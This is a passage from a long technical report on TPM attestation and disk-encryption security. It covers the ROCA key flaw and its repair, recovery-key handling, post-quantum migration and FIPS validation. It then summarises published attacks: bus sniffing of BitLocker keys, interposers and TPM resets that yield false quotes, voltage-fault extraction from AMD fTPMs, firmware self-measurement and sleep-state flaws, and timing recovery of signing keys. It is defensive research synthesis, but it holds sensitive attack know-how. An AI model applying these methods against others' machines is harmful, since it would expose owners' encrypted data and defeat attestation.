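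An RSA key is safe only if nobody can find the two large primes behind it. Infineon's library chose only primes that, when divided by a certain large number, left the same remainder as some power of 65,537. This narrowed the search for them. If the divisor were 210, for example, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders, but only 12 would fit the pattern. The real divisor was the product of more than a hundred small primes, and only a minute fraction of the possible remainders fitted. An attacker guesses part of the information about a prime's remainder, then uses a method developed by Don Coppersmith to recover the rest of the prime.

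The public key has the same pattern, because the product of two powers of 65,537 is also a power of 65,537. Both owners and attackers looking for targets could therefore test a key in microseconds.

Breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual size in a TPM, took at most about 141 years on one processor core and half that on average. The work is easy to split, so 1,000 cores could finish it in at most about 51 days. Nemec and colleagues estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 per key. At $20,000 each, attacking 10,000 machines would have cost $200 million, so the flaw mainly endangered selected targets.

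An attacker who broke an attestation key could forge quotes without touching the machine's TPM. However, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, noted that the flaw affected only RSA keys that the library itself had generated, so elliptic-curve keys and RSA keys from elsewhere were safe. Many endorsement keys may therefore have escaped the flaw because they were generated at the factory. Svenda and colleagues had two endorsement keys from affected Infineon versions, and neither showed the pattern, but two keys are far too few to settle the question. It matters because an owner can replace an attestation key but not the factory's endorsement key and its certificate.

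The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before announcing it. In October, Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) listed several ways for administrators to find affected PCs. After a Windows update, affected PCs recorded a warning in their event logs at every restart. Administrators could also run a script to check the TPM's firmware version, or look for a warning on the TPM management screen in Windows 10.

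Later that month, NSA's *RSA Key Generation Vulnerability Affecting Trusted Platform Modules* warned that several manufacturers whose products were common in the Department of Defense had shipped affected TPMs. The agency published its own detection tools and told administrators to clear each TPM after updating it and then set it up again.

Repairing a PC involved the following steps:

1. Install the Windows update, which could detect the flaw and made Windows generate new keys in software. Microsoft warned against updating the TPM first, because Windows could then no longer tell whether the machine had been affected.
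2. Retrieve the disk's recovery key, as Microsoft advised, in case the TPM update failed.
3. Install the TPM firmware update from the PC's manufacturer.
4. Clear the TPM so that it would generate new keys. On some versions of Windows, the administrator first had to suspend BitLocker.
5. Enrol the PC again in each service that used the old keys, such as Windows Hello for Business or virtual smart cards.

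Updating the firmware without the last two steps would have left weak keys in use. Clearing the TPM without a recovery plan could make data permanently unavailable.

The third step depended on the PC manufacturer. Acer's *How can I protect myself from the TPM vulnerability* told customers that firmware updates would start to appear "soon". Microsoft suggested that customers whose manufacturer never issued an update could rely on software keys or move important users to other machines.

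The consequences also varied by service. Microsoft's *BitLocker mitigation plan for vulnerability in TPM* explains that the flaw weakened BitLocker on TPM 1.2 but not on TPM 2.0. For device health attestation, Microsoft warned that an organisation could not trust reports from a compromised PC if its own server relied on the attestation key's certificate. It recommended using the cloud service or setting the server to check the endorsement certificate.

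Estonia had the same problem with its national identity cards. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates in a nationwide programme. They could do this because one state system had issued the certificates. By contrast, a department with affected PCs needed a fix from Infineon, an update from each PC manufacturer, detection tools from Microsoft or the NSA, and its own staff to re-enrol the machines. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA appears to have published a count of repaired machines.

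Later flaws have also required owners to replace keys. Svenda and colleagues found that an attacker could calculate some keys in older Intel TPMs from nine signatures, even if the owner had since updated the firmware. They also found that makers' security notices often omitted affected versions, so an owner who followed the notices could still keep a weak key.

### Who holds the recovery keys?

Clearing or replacing a TPM makes the disk key sealed to it inaccessible, so the owner needs the recovery key, which for BitLocker is a 48-digit number. Organisations usually have each PC upload its recovery key to a central directory, and help-desk staff give it to a locked-out user.

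If the directory is missing the number that unlocks a disk, the data on that disk may be lost. But the directory is a valuable target, because anyone who copies it can unlock any of the organisation's disks they steal. An organisation can restrict who may look up a number, log every lookup and replace each number after use. Staff also have to verify callers' identities, since a caller may have stolen the laptop.

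The directory that holds the recovery numbers has to stay available when other computers fail. If an update sends servers to the recovery screen and one of them hosts the directory, staff cannot look up the number they need to start that server. An offline copy avoids this problem but needs the same protection as the original.

A recovery key restores access only to the disk. It does not restore keys that existed only in the TPM, such as attestation keys or virtual smart card keys, so some users will need more help before they can log in to everything again.

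### A year with 100,000 machines

No published figures show how much of this work a large fleet creates, so this example uses invented rates. It assumes that the organisation replaces its PCs every five years, that every mainboard replacement also replaces the TPM, and that staff forget to suspend disk encryption in one in five TPM clearances.

| Event | Assumed share of machines per year | Enrolments | Disk recoveries |
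|---|---|---|---|
| A new PC replaces an old one | 20% | 20,000 | 0 |
| A technician replaces a mainboard | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Someone clears a TPM | 3% | 3,000 | 600 |
| An update or setting changes the boot measurements | 5% | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 25,000 | 7,600 |

Of the 25,000 enrolments, 5,000 are repeat enrolments of machines already in use. Over 250 working days, the organisation would handle 100 enrolments and about 30 recoveries a day.

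If 2% of enrolments fail and each failure takes an hour to fix, the fixes take 500 hours a year. Recoveries, at 20 minutes each, would take about another 2,500 hours. The total is roughly the work of two full-time employees, which is modest for a fleet of this size. But if the directory is missing 1% of recovery keys, 76 users a year will lose any data they had not backed up.

If updates changed the measurements on 1% of machines a year instead of 5%, the total would be 3,600 recoveries, and at 20% it would be 22,600.

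If a flaw like ROCA affected a tenth of the fleet and each repair took half an hour of staff time, the repairs would take 5,000 hours. This is more than the work of an ordinary year, and the organisation would want to finish it within weeks.

### Moving to quantum-resistant keys

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate RSA and elliptic-curve private keys, which would affect nearly every TPM now in use. The NSA (2024) has ruled out longer keys as a solution and wants new algorithms instead.

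The NSA's deadlines apply to national security systems, such as those that handle classified information. By default, according to Stern (2026), new acquisitions must be quantum-resistant from 2027, all equipment should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and all of these systems should be quantum-resistant by 2031. Some product lines may get their own dates. For other government systems, the NSA recommends the same algorithms and refers owners to NIST for the requirements.

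The approved algorithms include ML-DSA-87 for signatures and ML-KEM-1024 for establishing keys. A TPM would need ML-DSA-87 to sign quotes and could use ML-KEM-1024 in place of RSA encryption during credential activation. The current TPM 2.0 Library specification supports both families, but its publication does not add them to chips already in use.

Many of those chips lack even a suitable hash function. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) recommend at least SHA-384 for measured boot in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, because quantum computers would also weaken hash functions, though less severely. Svenda and colleagues found that only 28% of the TPM firmware versions in their data, collected up to 2023, supported SHA-384. The PC specification required it by 2020, but most of the firmware in the study followed earlier versions of the TPM standard.

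Signature size is another obstacle. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, about 18 times as long as a 2048-bit RSA signature. Many existing TPMs limit messages to about 4,096 bytes, so the signature would not fit. D'Onghia and Lioy favour FN-DSA for attestation because it is fast, and its signatures are also much smaller, at 666 to 1,280 bytes. But Stern does not list FN-DSA among the algorithms approved for national security systems, and NIST had not yet published the FN-DSA standard when D'Onghia and Lioy wrote.

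A manufacturer might be able to overcome these limits with a firmware update, but the TPM would also need a new endorsement key and a certificate for it. The manufacturer could use the old RSA key to confirm that it was certifying the right chip, but this would be safe only until an attacker had a quantum computer that could break that key. The update process would also need quantum-resistant signatures, or an attacker with such a computer could forge the firmware.

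It is unclear whether any maker will offer such an upgrade for TPMs already in PCs, so owners should probably plan to replace the hardware. The imaginary organisation with a five-year cycle could replace its whole fleet between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031, but only if suitable TPMs were available from the first year.

### FIPS validation

US federal agencies generally have to use cryptographic products that NIST's validation programme has approved under the FIPS 140 standard, now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026, after which agencies were to rely on them only in existing systems. A TPM with a FIPS 140-2 certificate may therefore no longer qualify for a new purchase.

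Svenda and colleagues counted 27 FIPS certificates for TPM 2.0 products up to 2023, and 58 under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The certificates covered discrete TPMs from Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, and virtual TPMs from Microsoft. They found none for Intel's or AMD's integrated TPMs or for those based on Pluton, a Microsoft-designed security processor. No more recent public count appears to exist, and makers may have obtained more certificates since 2023. A buyer has to look up the exact model and firmware version in NIST's database.

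Some chips with the ROCA flaw had passed FIPS validation. Validation can also complicate a repair, because a certificate covers particular firmware versions. Infineon obtained Common Criteria certification for a corrected version about six months after the researchers reported the flaw, a pace Svenda and colleagues describe as notably fast. Until corrected firmware is certified, an agency may have to choose between it and certified firmware with a known flaw. TPMs with quantum-resistant algorithms will also need new validation, so the first models may reach the market before agencies can freely buy them.

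## What can someone with physical access do to the evidence?

A verifier with complete reference values and well-managed keys can still accept false evidence from a machine that someone has opened. In PCs with a discrete TPM, the weak point is the motherboard bus that carries measurements to the TPM and unsealed secrets back, often without encryption.

Someone who only reads this traffic can copy a secret that the TPM releases, such as a disk encryption key, but the PCR values and any quote the TPM signs stay correct. Someone who changes the traffic or resets the TPM can make its PCRs hold the values of a healthy boot while other software is running. The TPM then signs a false quote with its genuine key. Only this second kind of attack defeats attestation, but most published tests have targeted disk keys.

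### Reading a disk key from the bus

By default, BitLocker requires no input from the user before Windows starts. The TPM checks the PCRs and sends the disk's key across the bus to the processor. A thief can therefore turn on a stolen laptop, let it start normally and record the key as it crosses the bus. The thief can then use the key to read the disk on another computer, without getting past the Windows login screen.

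Around 2005, Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel, researchers in Leuven, recorded TPM traffic for their paper *Analyzing trusted platform communication*. They connected a logic analyser, which records electrical signals, to an IBM desktop whose TPM sat on a small plug-in board. The computer loaded its firmware over the same bus, which produced more traffic than the analyser could store, so they built a filter that passed on only the TPM traffic. They watched the firmware extend the PCRs but did not extract any keys.

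By 2019 the equipment had become cheap. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes how a tester read the keys of an HP laptop with TPM 1.2 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with TPM 2.0. A programmable board costing about NZ$40 was enough for the Surface, although the tester had to solder wires to the TPM and damaged the screen while opening the case. TPM 2.0 can encrypt its replies, but Windows did not use this feature. Microsoft replied that it already knew of the attack and that BitLocker's default configuration was not meant to stop it. It advised worried customers to require a PIN or another credential before start-up.

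In 2021 the Dolos Group, a security consultancy, showed how an attacker could use one laptop to get into a company's internal network. According to *Defeating Microsoft's Trusted Platform Module*, a client gave the testers a new Lenovo with the organisation's standard security software, but no login details. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* (2021) lists the laptop's protections, which included Secure Boot, a firmware password, locked-down USB ports and full disk encryption. None of these stopped the testers, because the laptop started Windows without asking for a PIN. They read the disk encryption key, decrypted a copy of the drive and ran it as a virtual machine with a backdoor. The copy then connected to the internal network through the laptop's automatic VPN. The Dolos Group says an attacker with the right equipment could do all of this in under 30 minutes without soldering.

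Later tests suggest that business laptops remained exposed. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) describes an attack on a Dell Latitude E5470 running Windows 11. The model is fairly old, but NVISO chose it because its research indicated that current Dell and HP business laptops with discrete TPMs work the same way. The consultancy SCRT says in *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024) that its testers can break BitLocker on Lenovo, HP and Dell business laptops in a few minutes. They often "borrow" an employee's laptop, compromise it and return it before the employee notices.

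| Tester | Machine | Main equipment | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Security, 2019 | HP laptop and Surface Pro 3 | Logic analyser, or a programmable board for about NZ$40 | Not given |
| Dolos Group, 2021 | Lenovo laptop | Logic analyser | Under 30 minutes, including entry to the company network |
| NVISO, 2024 | Dell Latitude E5470 | Logic analyser for about €300 | A few hours at most |
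| SCRT, 2024 | Lenovo, HP and Dell business laptops | Inexpensive hardware | A few minutes |

The machines in these tests had discrete TPMs and started without a PIN, which seems to be a common combination. Every Lenovo, HP and Dell laptop that SCRT had assessed over four years had a discrete TPM, and Compass Security's *Bypassing BitLocker Encryption* (2025) reports that the stolen laptops in its exercises usually have no start-up PIN. It also describes bus reading as well known and taught in public courses. Both companies sell security testing and see only their own clients' machines, so their experience does not show what share of all laptops is exposed.

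A stolen disk key can also weaken attestation indirectly. NVISO points out that it lets an attacker write to the disk as well as read it. The attacker could then alter a part of Windows that measured boot does not cover and return the laptop. The laptop's next quote would be accurate and match the reference values, even though the machine was compromised.

### What a start-up PIN changes

A start-up PIN blocks this attack unless the attacker knows the PIN. The TPM checks the PIN before it releases anything, and it limits the number of guesses.

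When a PIN is set, BitLocker also adds its own layer of encryption. SCRT's testers discovered this when they recorded the bus traffic of a laptop with a PIN and could not find the disk key in it. They reproduced the start-up on a virtual machine with a software TPM and traced how Windows handled the PIN. Windows hashes the PIN about a million times to produce a key, which it needs to decrypt the intermediate key that the TPM releases. An outsider who records the traffic therefore gets only the encrypted intermediate key.

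An employee who knows the PIN can still combine it with the recorded traffic to decrypt the disk. This might let an employee without administrator rights take full control of a work laptop and switch off its security software. An outsider could do the same after tricking the employee into revealing the PIN. SCRT still strongly recommends a PIN, because the attacker then needs both the PIN and temporary possession of the laptop.

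PINs are less practical for servers, which often have to restart at night with no one present. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* suggests that a server could instead attest to a remote service, which would supply the disk key only to an approved machine. The service could refuse a stolen server or log a suspicious series of restarts, but the disk's safety would depend on the quote being true.

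BitLocker's PIN controls the release of the disk key. It does not protect quotes, because the TPM accepts new measurements without a PIN. If someone has fitted a device to the bus that changes measurements, the machine will produce false evidence even when an honest user enters the correct PIN.

### How a genuine TPM signs a false quote

In the earlier three-digit example, the attacker's software could not hide an altered boot loader because the loader's measurement of 901 changed the register's final value from 186 to 070.

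Someone with physical access can use an interposer on the bus to make an altered machine pass attestation. When the firmware sends the altered loader's measurement, 901, the interposer replaces it with the genuine loader's, 275, before it reaches the TPM. The register goes from 412 to 514, then 186, just as on a healthy machine. The altered software sends the verifier a clean event log, which also replays to 186. The quote has a valid signature and the verifier's nonce, so it passes every check.

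An attacker can achieve the same result without changing any traffic by resetting the TPM but not the computer. The register returns to 000, and the attacker's software then enters the healthy measurements, 412, 275 and 638.

Kursawe and colleagues predicted both attacks but did not attempt them. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018), working at the security company NCC Group, built an interposer that uses an inexpensive microcontroller and can replace a measurement on its way to the TPM. Boone estimated that a practised attacker could fit one in seconds if the TPM is on a plug-in card.

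Boone also used the interposer to attack the computer itself. Linux can use the TPM as a source of random numbers, and the interposer could replace these with numbers the attacker chose. A reply with a false length could crash the Linux kernel. In a brief review of open-source software that communicates with TPMs, NCC Group found more than 30 similar memory errors, which occurred because the programmers had trusted whatever arrived from the chip.

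TPM Genie worked only on I2C, a bus common in small devices, while PCs more often use LPC or SPI. Boone still planned to add support for these faster buses and explicit support for TPM 2.0, and thought this might require faster hardware. He demonstrated false PCR values but does not describe sending a forged quote to a remote verifier.

The best recent evidence comes from *Not Discrete Enough*, by Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025). They revived a reset attack that Bernhard Kauer found on a TPM 1.1 in 2004 and tried it on a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop and a desktop PC with an ASRock B850 Pro motherboard. Both had an Infineon TPM 2.0 and ran Windows 11 with BitLocker in its default configuration.

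They started each computer with Linux from a USB drive. Secure Boot allowed this because the Linux boot loader had a valid signature, but the PCRs recorded that the machine had not started Windows, so the TPM would not release the disk key. They then reset the TPM electrically while Linux kept running, and their software entered the measurements of a normal Windows start. The TPM released the key, and they could read and change everything on the Windows drive. This took less than ten minutes of physical access to each machine and at most $5 worth of cables.

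The attack works because measurements are not secret. The machine's event log contains most of the values, and anyone who understands the format can calculate the rest from public information. A verifier needs access to these values to interpret a quote. Werling and colleagues think hiding the PCRs and the log would therefore interfere with attestation, and would still not stop a determined attacker.

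Werling and colleagues argue that a reset is easier than reading the bus. They quote prices from about $10 to $1,499 for bus-reading equipment. With a reset, the attacker has to reach only one suitable electrical connection instead of every signal line on the bus, and does the rest in software. The easier access matters more than saving a few dollars on equipment.

The experiment covered only two machines, both with the same model of TPM. The desktop's TPM was a plug-in module, and the team needed circuit diagrams from the Internet to find a suitable connection in the laptop. They acknowledge that some motherboards may link the TPM's reset to the whole computer's. The results therefore don't show that every discrete TPM is equally exposed.

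They also tested the release of a disk key, not a remote quote. BitLocker checked only PCRs 7 and 11, while a verifier may require many more. But a TPM signs whatever values its PCRs hold, so an attacker who can rebuild the values BitLocker expects could probably rebuild the others in the same way. Software alone can also cause such a reset on some machines.

### A certified chip on an unprotected bus

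TPM makers work hard to protect the chip. Boone describes a 2010 attack in which Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip. He had to dissolve the packaging with acid and use a focused ion beam, an expensive laboratory instrument, to reach the circuits. An interposer leaves the chip intact and avoids all of these defences.

An attacker could remove the TPM and feed it measurements from other equipment. A security certificate for the TPM therefore provides little evidence of where its measurements came from, and the endorsement and platform certificates do not show that the processor sent the measurements now in the PCRs.

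The replies that the processor receives over the bus may also come from something other than the real TPM. Boone found no driver that checked the endorsement certificate before using the chip. An interposer could therefore present its own public key, receive secrets the computer had encrypted for the TPM, and pass messages on in both directions.

Making the bus harder to reach makes an attack more difficult. Boone recommends soldering the TPM to the motherboard, covering it with a shield and resin, and running the bus through the board's inner layers. Some laptops also have a switch that detects when someone opens the case, and they can then require an administrator's password. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* notes that on older Lenovo models an intruder could easily clear the record that the case had been opened, and that the switch cannot make the TPM erase its secrets.

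### Can encryption protect the bus?

TPM 2.0 supports encrypted sessions. The computer generates a random value and encrypts it with one of the TPM's public keys, and both sides derive a session key from that value. They can then use this key to encrypt secrets and add codes that reveal any change to a message. Encrypted sessions prevent someone from simply reading the disk key off the bus, but NVISO reported in 2024 that Microsoft had not implemented them for BitLocker.

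Encryption is less useful against an active attacker. Before opening a session, the computer must check that the public key belongs to the right TPM and not to an interposer. Even a secure session protects only the software that opened it. Werling and colleagues ran their own Linux system, so after the reset they could open a legitimate session and enter false measurements through it.

In 2024, Linux developers added protected sessions for the kernel's own TPM commands. The session keys depend on a value that changes whenever the TPM resets, so the kernel may be able to detect an unexpected reset. In 2025, the maintainers turned the feature off by default because it did not perform well enough, particularly with IMA, which extends a PCR very often. Whoever builds the kernel can choose whether to turn the protection back on, so an attacker who supplies the kernel can leave it off.

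For stronger protection, the TPM has to authenticate the processor and the firmware it is running. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft that the group published for comment in May, proposes a way to do this. It assumes an attacker who can read, change, drop or redirect messages, steal the TPM, or start the processor with firmware of their own. The design relies on a separate root of trust inside the processor's package:

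1. The root of trust measures the early firmware and derives a signing key that depends on the result. Different firmware would get a different key.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public identity key and records it in the root of trust. The certificate for the signing key then also identifies the TPM.
3. The firmware uses the signing key to open an encrypted and authenticated session with the TPM.
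4. It creates a marker in the TPM that a reset would erase. It then changes its signing key, so later software cannot create the marker again.
5. If the software detects that a message has been lost or altered, it disables the signing key until the computer restarts.
6. The verifier checks the certificates of the processor and the TPM, uses the platform certificate to confirm that the two belong together, and looks for evidence that the marker is still present.

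An attacker can connect a second TPM, send it the true measurements of a malicious boot loader, send clean measurements to the original TPM, and then reconnect the original. No message appears to be missing. The proposed design defends against this by recording in the processor's certificate which TPM received the measurements. Each later stage has to check that it is still communicating with that TPM.

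The group would prefer to store the firmware's measurements in the processor's own root of trust, where an interposer on the TPM bus cannot reach them. The group says a verifier should avoid relying on ordinary PCR values for the firmware that runs on the processor. The TPM would still be useful for features the root of trust lacks, but it would no longer be the main source of evidence about how the machine started.

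The group also warns that an interposer attack may not require a visit to the data centre. Some servers already have a programmable chip between the processor and the TPM, and an attacker who gains remote control of that chip might be able to alter the traffic between them.

The draft does not cover attacks that open a chip's package, steal keys from inside it, read secrets from memory or exploit unknown bugs in approved firmware. It also does not address the effect on boot time. The draft presents no test results, and the group tells designers not to build products from it yet. Existing office PCs may lack the necessary root of trust, so the design offers them little immediate help.

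### Fault attacks on integrated TPMs

An integrated TPM has no exposed bus to the processor, so it avoids the cheap attacks described above. In a December 2025 conference talk, Werling and colleagues rated integrated TPMs and start-up PINs as strong countermeasures to the reset attack, firmware passwords as limited, and bus encryption as ineffective. They rated the PIN as a protection for disk encryption, not for quotes.

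The security of an integrated TPM depends on the part of the processor that runs it. AMD's integrated TPMs run on a small security processor inside the main chip. This processor normally runs only firmware that AMD has signed, but in *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) made it accept a false key and run their own code by briefly lowering its supply voltage at the right moment.

"faulTPM: Exposing AMD fTPMs' Deepest Secrets" describes an attack that extracts a secret unique to each chip and uses it to decrypt the TPM's stored data, which AMD keeps in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. The attack worked on a Lenovo laptop and an ASRock motherboard with two different processors, from AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. The equipment cost under $200, and an experienced attacker needed two to three hours for a new machine. Once the secret had been extracted, the rest of the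 attack could be repeated in about 15 minutes, so someone could extract the secret before delivery and return for the data later.

AMD could not fix the affected chips with an ordinary update, because the weakness is in the hardware and its permanent start-up code. Jacob and colleagues note that Intel had added circuits to its equivalent security processor to detect such faults, but they did not test Intel's chips.

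The attack also removes the TPM's limit on PIN guesses. BitLocker's own encryption still slows the attacker down, but only a long password gives much protection. Jacob and colleagues estimated the time to guess typical passwords chosen by people, assuming 1,000 attempts per second after the fault attack and one attempt every ten minutes on an intact discrete TPM:

| PIN or password | Integrated TPM after the attack | Intact discrete TPM |
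|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

Some other software was more vulnerable, including systemd-cryptenroll, a Linux tool for setting up disk encryption. It relied on the TPM to check the PIN and did not use the PIN in the encryption itself, so once the team had the TPM's data, they no longer needed to guess the PIN. They proposed a fix to the tool's developers.

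A fault attack could be more damaging to attestation than an interposer. Jacob and colleagues did not forge a quote, but their attack exposes private keys that the TPM protects. An attacker who copied an attestation key could presumably use another computer to sign any PCR values until the owner removed the key from the verifier. An attacker with an interposer does not get a copy of the key, and so has to keep control of the real TPM.

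### Which type should a buyer choose?

The two Berlin studies make different recommendations, although Werling and Seifert worked on both. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues preferred discrete TPMs for most purposes because they knew of nobody who had extracted the complete contents of one, and because a discrete TPM would still limit PIN guesses. They made an exception for disks without a PIN, where reading the bus was easier than attacking AMD's processor. In 2025, Werling and colleagues recommended integrated TPMs for all new designs after resetting discrete ones with a few dollars' worth of cable.

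The disagreement is partly about what the owner needs to protect. Attestation requires a TPM to keep its private keys secret, which a discrete TPM does better, and to receive true measurements, which an integrated TPM does better. For a laptop that a thief might have for ten minutes, the integrated TPM is probably safer. The choice is harder if the attacker can keep the machine for days, and hardest if the machine's owner wants to deceive the verifier, as might happen with AI chips.

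The NSA accepts both discrete and integrated TPMs for Instruction 8500.01, contrary to reports that it demands discrete ones. It describes discrete TPMs as more exposed to eavesdropping and probing, but often better certified and better protected against tampering. Integrated TPMs are far less exposed to eavesdropping, but they may have lower FIPS ratings and may leak information through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. The NSA considers neither type better in every case and bases the choice on the needs of each mission.

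The NSA recommends adding a BitLocker PIN as an interim measure until bus encryption becomes widely available. The 2025 reset attack suggests that offices should keep the PIN even then, because bus encryption alone would not have stopped it.

A federal buyer may have fewer options than this guidance implies. If Intel's and AMD's integrated TPMs still lack FIPS certificates, an office that needs a validated product might have to buy a discrete TPM and protect the bus as well as it can.

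## What happens when the firmware or the TPM itself is flawed?

An attacker who can only run software on a machine may still be able to forge its evidence if the firmware that takes the first measurement is malicious or lets software reset the TPM, or if the TPM's own code has a bug. These flaws matter more for most fleets than interposers do, because remote attestation exists mainly to catch attackers who control a machine's software.

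### The first code measures itself

A TPM records whatever it receives, and nothing runs early enough to measure the first code, so that code usually has to measure itself.

In the three-digit example, the genuine firmware has a measurement of 412. Suppose an attacker replaces it with firmware whose true measurement is 733. The new firmware can send the TPM 412 instead of 733, then 275 and 638 for the boot loader and kernel, and the register still ends at 186. The altered boot loader could not avoid detection this way because the genuine firmware had already recorded its measurement.

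This matters because the first code can sometimes be changed. In *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013), Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined how a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop started. They worked at MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. The laptop's root of trust for measurement was part of its replaceable firmware and did not meet the Trusted Computing Group's specification or NIST's guidance.

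Researchers wrote a 51-byte change to a laptop's firmware, called "tick", that sent the TPM a stored measurement of the clean firmware. A verifier would therefore have concluded that the firmware was unmodified. A second program, "flea", survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy. An administrator who reinstalled the firmware as a precaution could still have had an infected laptop whose measurements matched those of a clean one.

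The demonstration used one model, but Butterworth and colleagues say that every root of trust for measurement they had seen was in replaceable firmware. The finding is 13 years old, and some newer PCs have hardware that checks the firmware before it runs.

To use such malware, an attacker first has to get it into the firmware chip, which PC makers usually try to prevent by accepting only signed updates. Kallenberg, Butterworth and colleagues explain in *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement* that Intel's chipsets have settings that block writing to the chip, but the firmware has to configure them correctly each time the PC starts, and the PC maker has to write an update routine that works with them. The firmware therefore largely has to protect itself, and a mistake in either the configuration or the update routine can let an attacker install unsigned firmware.

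MITRE addressed this by timing the measurement. The team moved an existing open-source program from the Windows kernel into the laptop's firmware, where it checked the firmware and used the TPM to time the check. Xeno Kovah, one of the researchers, told AFCEA that a faked check takes longer than a real one because the malware has extra work to do. The system detected both tick and flea. A verifier would presumably need to know how long the check should take on each computer model, which adds another reference value to those that fleet operators already struggle to obtain.

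### Two flaws in waking from sleep

Even firmware that has not been tampered with can let an attacker erase the TPM's record of the boot process. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues at South Korea's National Security Research Institute found two ways this could happen when a PC wakes from sleep. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the operating system and boot loader but has no physical access and cannot install unauthorised firmware.

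In the most common kind of deep sleep, a PC cuts power to nearly everything except its memory. The TPM loses power too, so the operating system is supposed to tell it to save its PCR values first. When the PC wakes, the firmware tells the TPM to restore them.

A compromised operating system can skip the first instruction, leaving the TPM with nothing to restore. Under the older TPM 1.2 specification, the TPM stops working until the computer restarts. Under TPM 2.0, it reports an error but can still start again with empty registers. The firmware was expected to take "corrective action," but the specification did not require this or explain what to do. On a PC whose firmware did nothing, the altered software, still running from memory, could enter the measurements of a healthy boot that it had copied from the event log.

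Han and colleagues tested 11 configurations of PCs and mainboards:

| TPM version | Configurations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6, from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS | Software could reset the TPM on all 6 and restore healthy values on 5 |
| 1.2 | 5, from Lenovo, Dell, HP and Gigabyte | Software could not reset any: 4 TPMs stopped working, and 1 kept its values |

One Dell desktop was vulnerable with TPM 2.0 but not with TPM 1.2, even though the firmware version was the same. On that machine, moving to TPM 2.0, the version the NSA recommends, introduced this weakness.

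The forgery failed on the Gigabyte board because of another fault. The board's event log listed two measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM, so replaying the log did not reproduce the real PCR values. A verifier would have found the same mismatch on an uncompromised machine of the same model.

All the TPMs were discrete chips, and 11 configurations are too few to estimate how many PCs were exposed. But all six configurations with TPM 2.0 failed, across four manufacturers, which supports the team's view that the specification was at fault rather than one company's programmers.

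The second flaw was in tboot, an open-source program that starts a fresh chain of measurements on Intel PCs after the ordinary boot. The measurements covered tboot's code but not some of the data that determined which functions it called. An attacker who changed that data before the PC slept could make tboot record false measurements when the PC woke. Han and colleagues demonstrated this on four configurations, with both versions of the TPM. The others either lacked the necessary Intel feature or did not work with tboot.

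The tboot flaw was easy to repair. The project accepted the researchers' patch, and owners had one program to update. The TPM 2.0 flaw needed new firmware for each affected model. Intel and Dell were preparing updates when the paper appeared. Until an update arrived, an owner could turn off deep sleep if the firmware's menu allowed it. Han and colleagues also wanted the specification to make TPM 2.0 stop working in this situation, as TPM 1.2 does, because a verifier can recognise a TPM that has stopped working.

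### A reset pin that firmware left unlocked

Werling and colleagues needed to open a machine to reset its discrete TPM with a cable. *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) describes how software alone could do this on some Intel machines.

The chipset sends the TPM's reset signal through one of its pins. Hardware normally controls this pin, but many chipset pins have several uses, and software can choose between them. Intel lets the boot firmware lock the choice before any other software runs. If the firmware does not lock it, the operating system can take control of the pin, reset the TPM, and then enter any measurements.

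The article reports finding no device on sale with the lock set correctly. Coreboot, an open-source firmware project, had code for the lock, but the code did not work on most older platforms. The article is good evidence that the flaw existed, but it does not list the machines examined, so it is poor evidence of how common the flaw was.

Intel learned of the problem in February 2024 and replied that its own products were not directly affected, because its confidential guide for firmware writers explains when to set the lock. According to the author, Intel first said that only the PC maker MSI was affected, then that other partners might be, and promised to inform them. Intel did not assign a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. Many organisations use these numbers to find which machines need repair, so an office could have vulnerable PCs and never see a warning.

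### Recovering a signing key with a stopwatch

Flaws in the TPM itself can be worse than flaws in the firmware, because an attacker may no longer need to feed it false measurements. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) recovered private signing keys from two kinds of TPM by measuring how long each signature took.

Both TPMs had flaws in how they made elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature, the TPM picks a secret one-time number, *k*. In the common ECDSA scheme, it combines *k* with the private key *d* and the hash of the message *h*:

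s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and *n* is a large public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

With toy numbers, let *n* be 97, *h* 20, *r* 5 and *s* 73. Someone who learns that *k* was 9 calculates 9 × 73 − 20 = 637, which leaves a remainder of 55 when divided by 97. Dividing 55 by 5 gives the private key, 11.

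The TPMs finished sooner when *k* began with more binary zeros, so the timing revealed roughly how many there were, but not the rest of *k*. One random number in 16 begins with at least four binary zeros. For Intel's integrated TPM, 78 signatures of this kind were usually enough to work out the key, so the attacker needed about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in total.

| Attacker's access | TPM | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
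|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator on the machine | Intel, integrated | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
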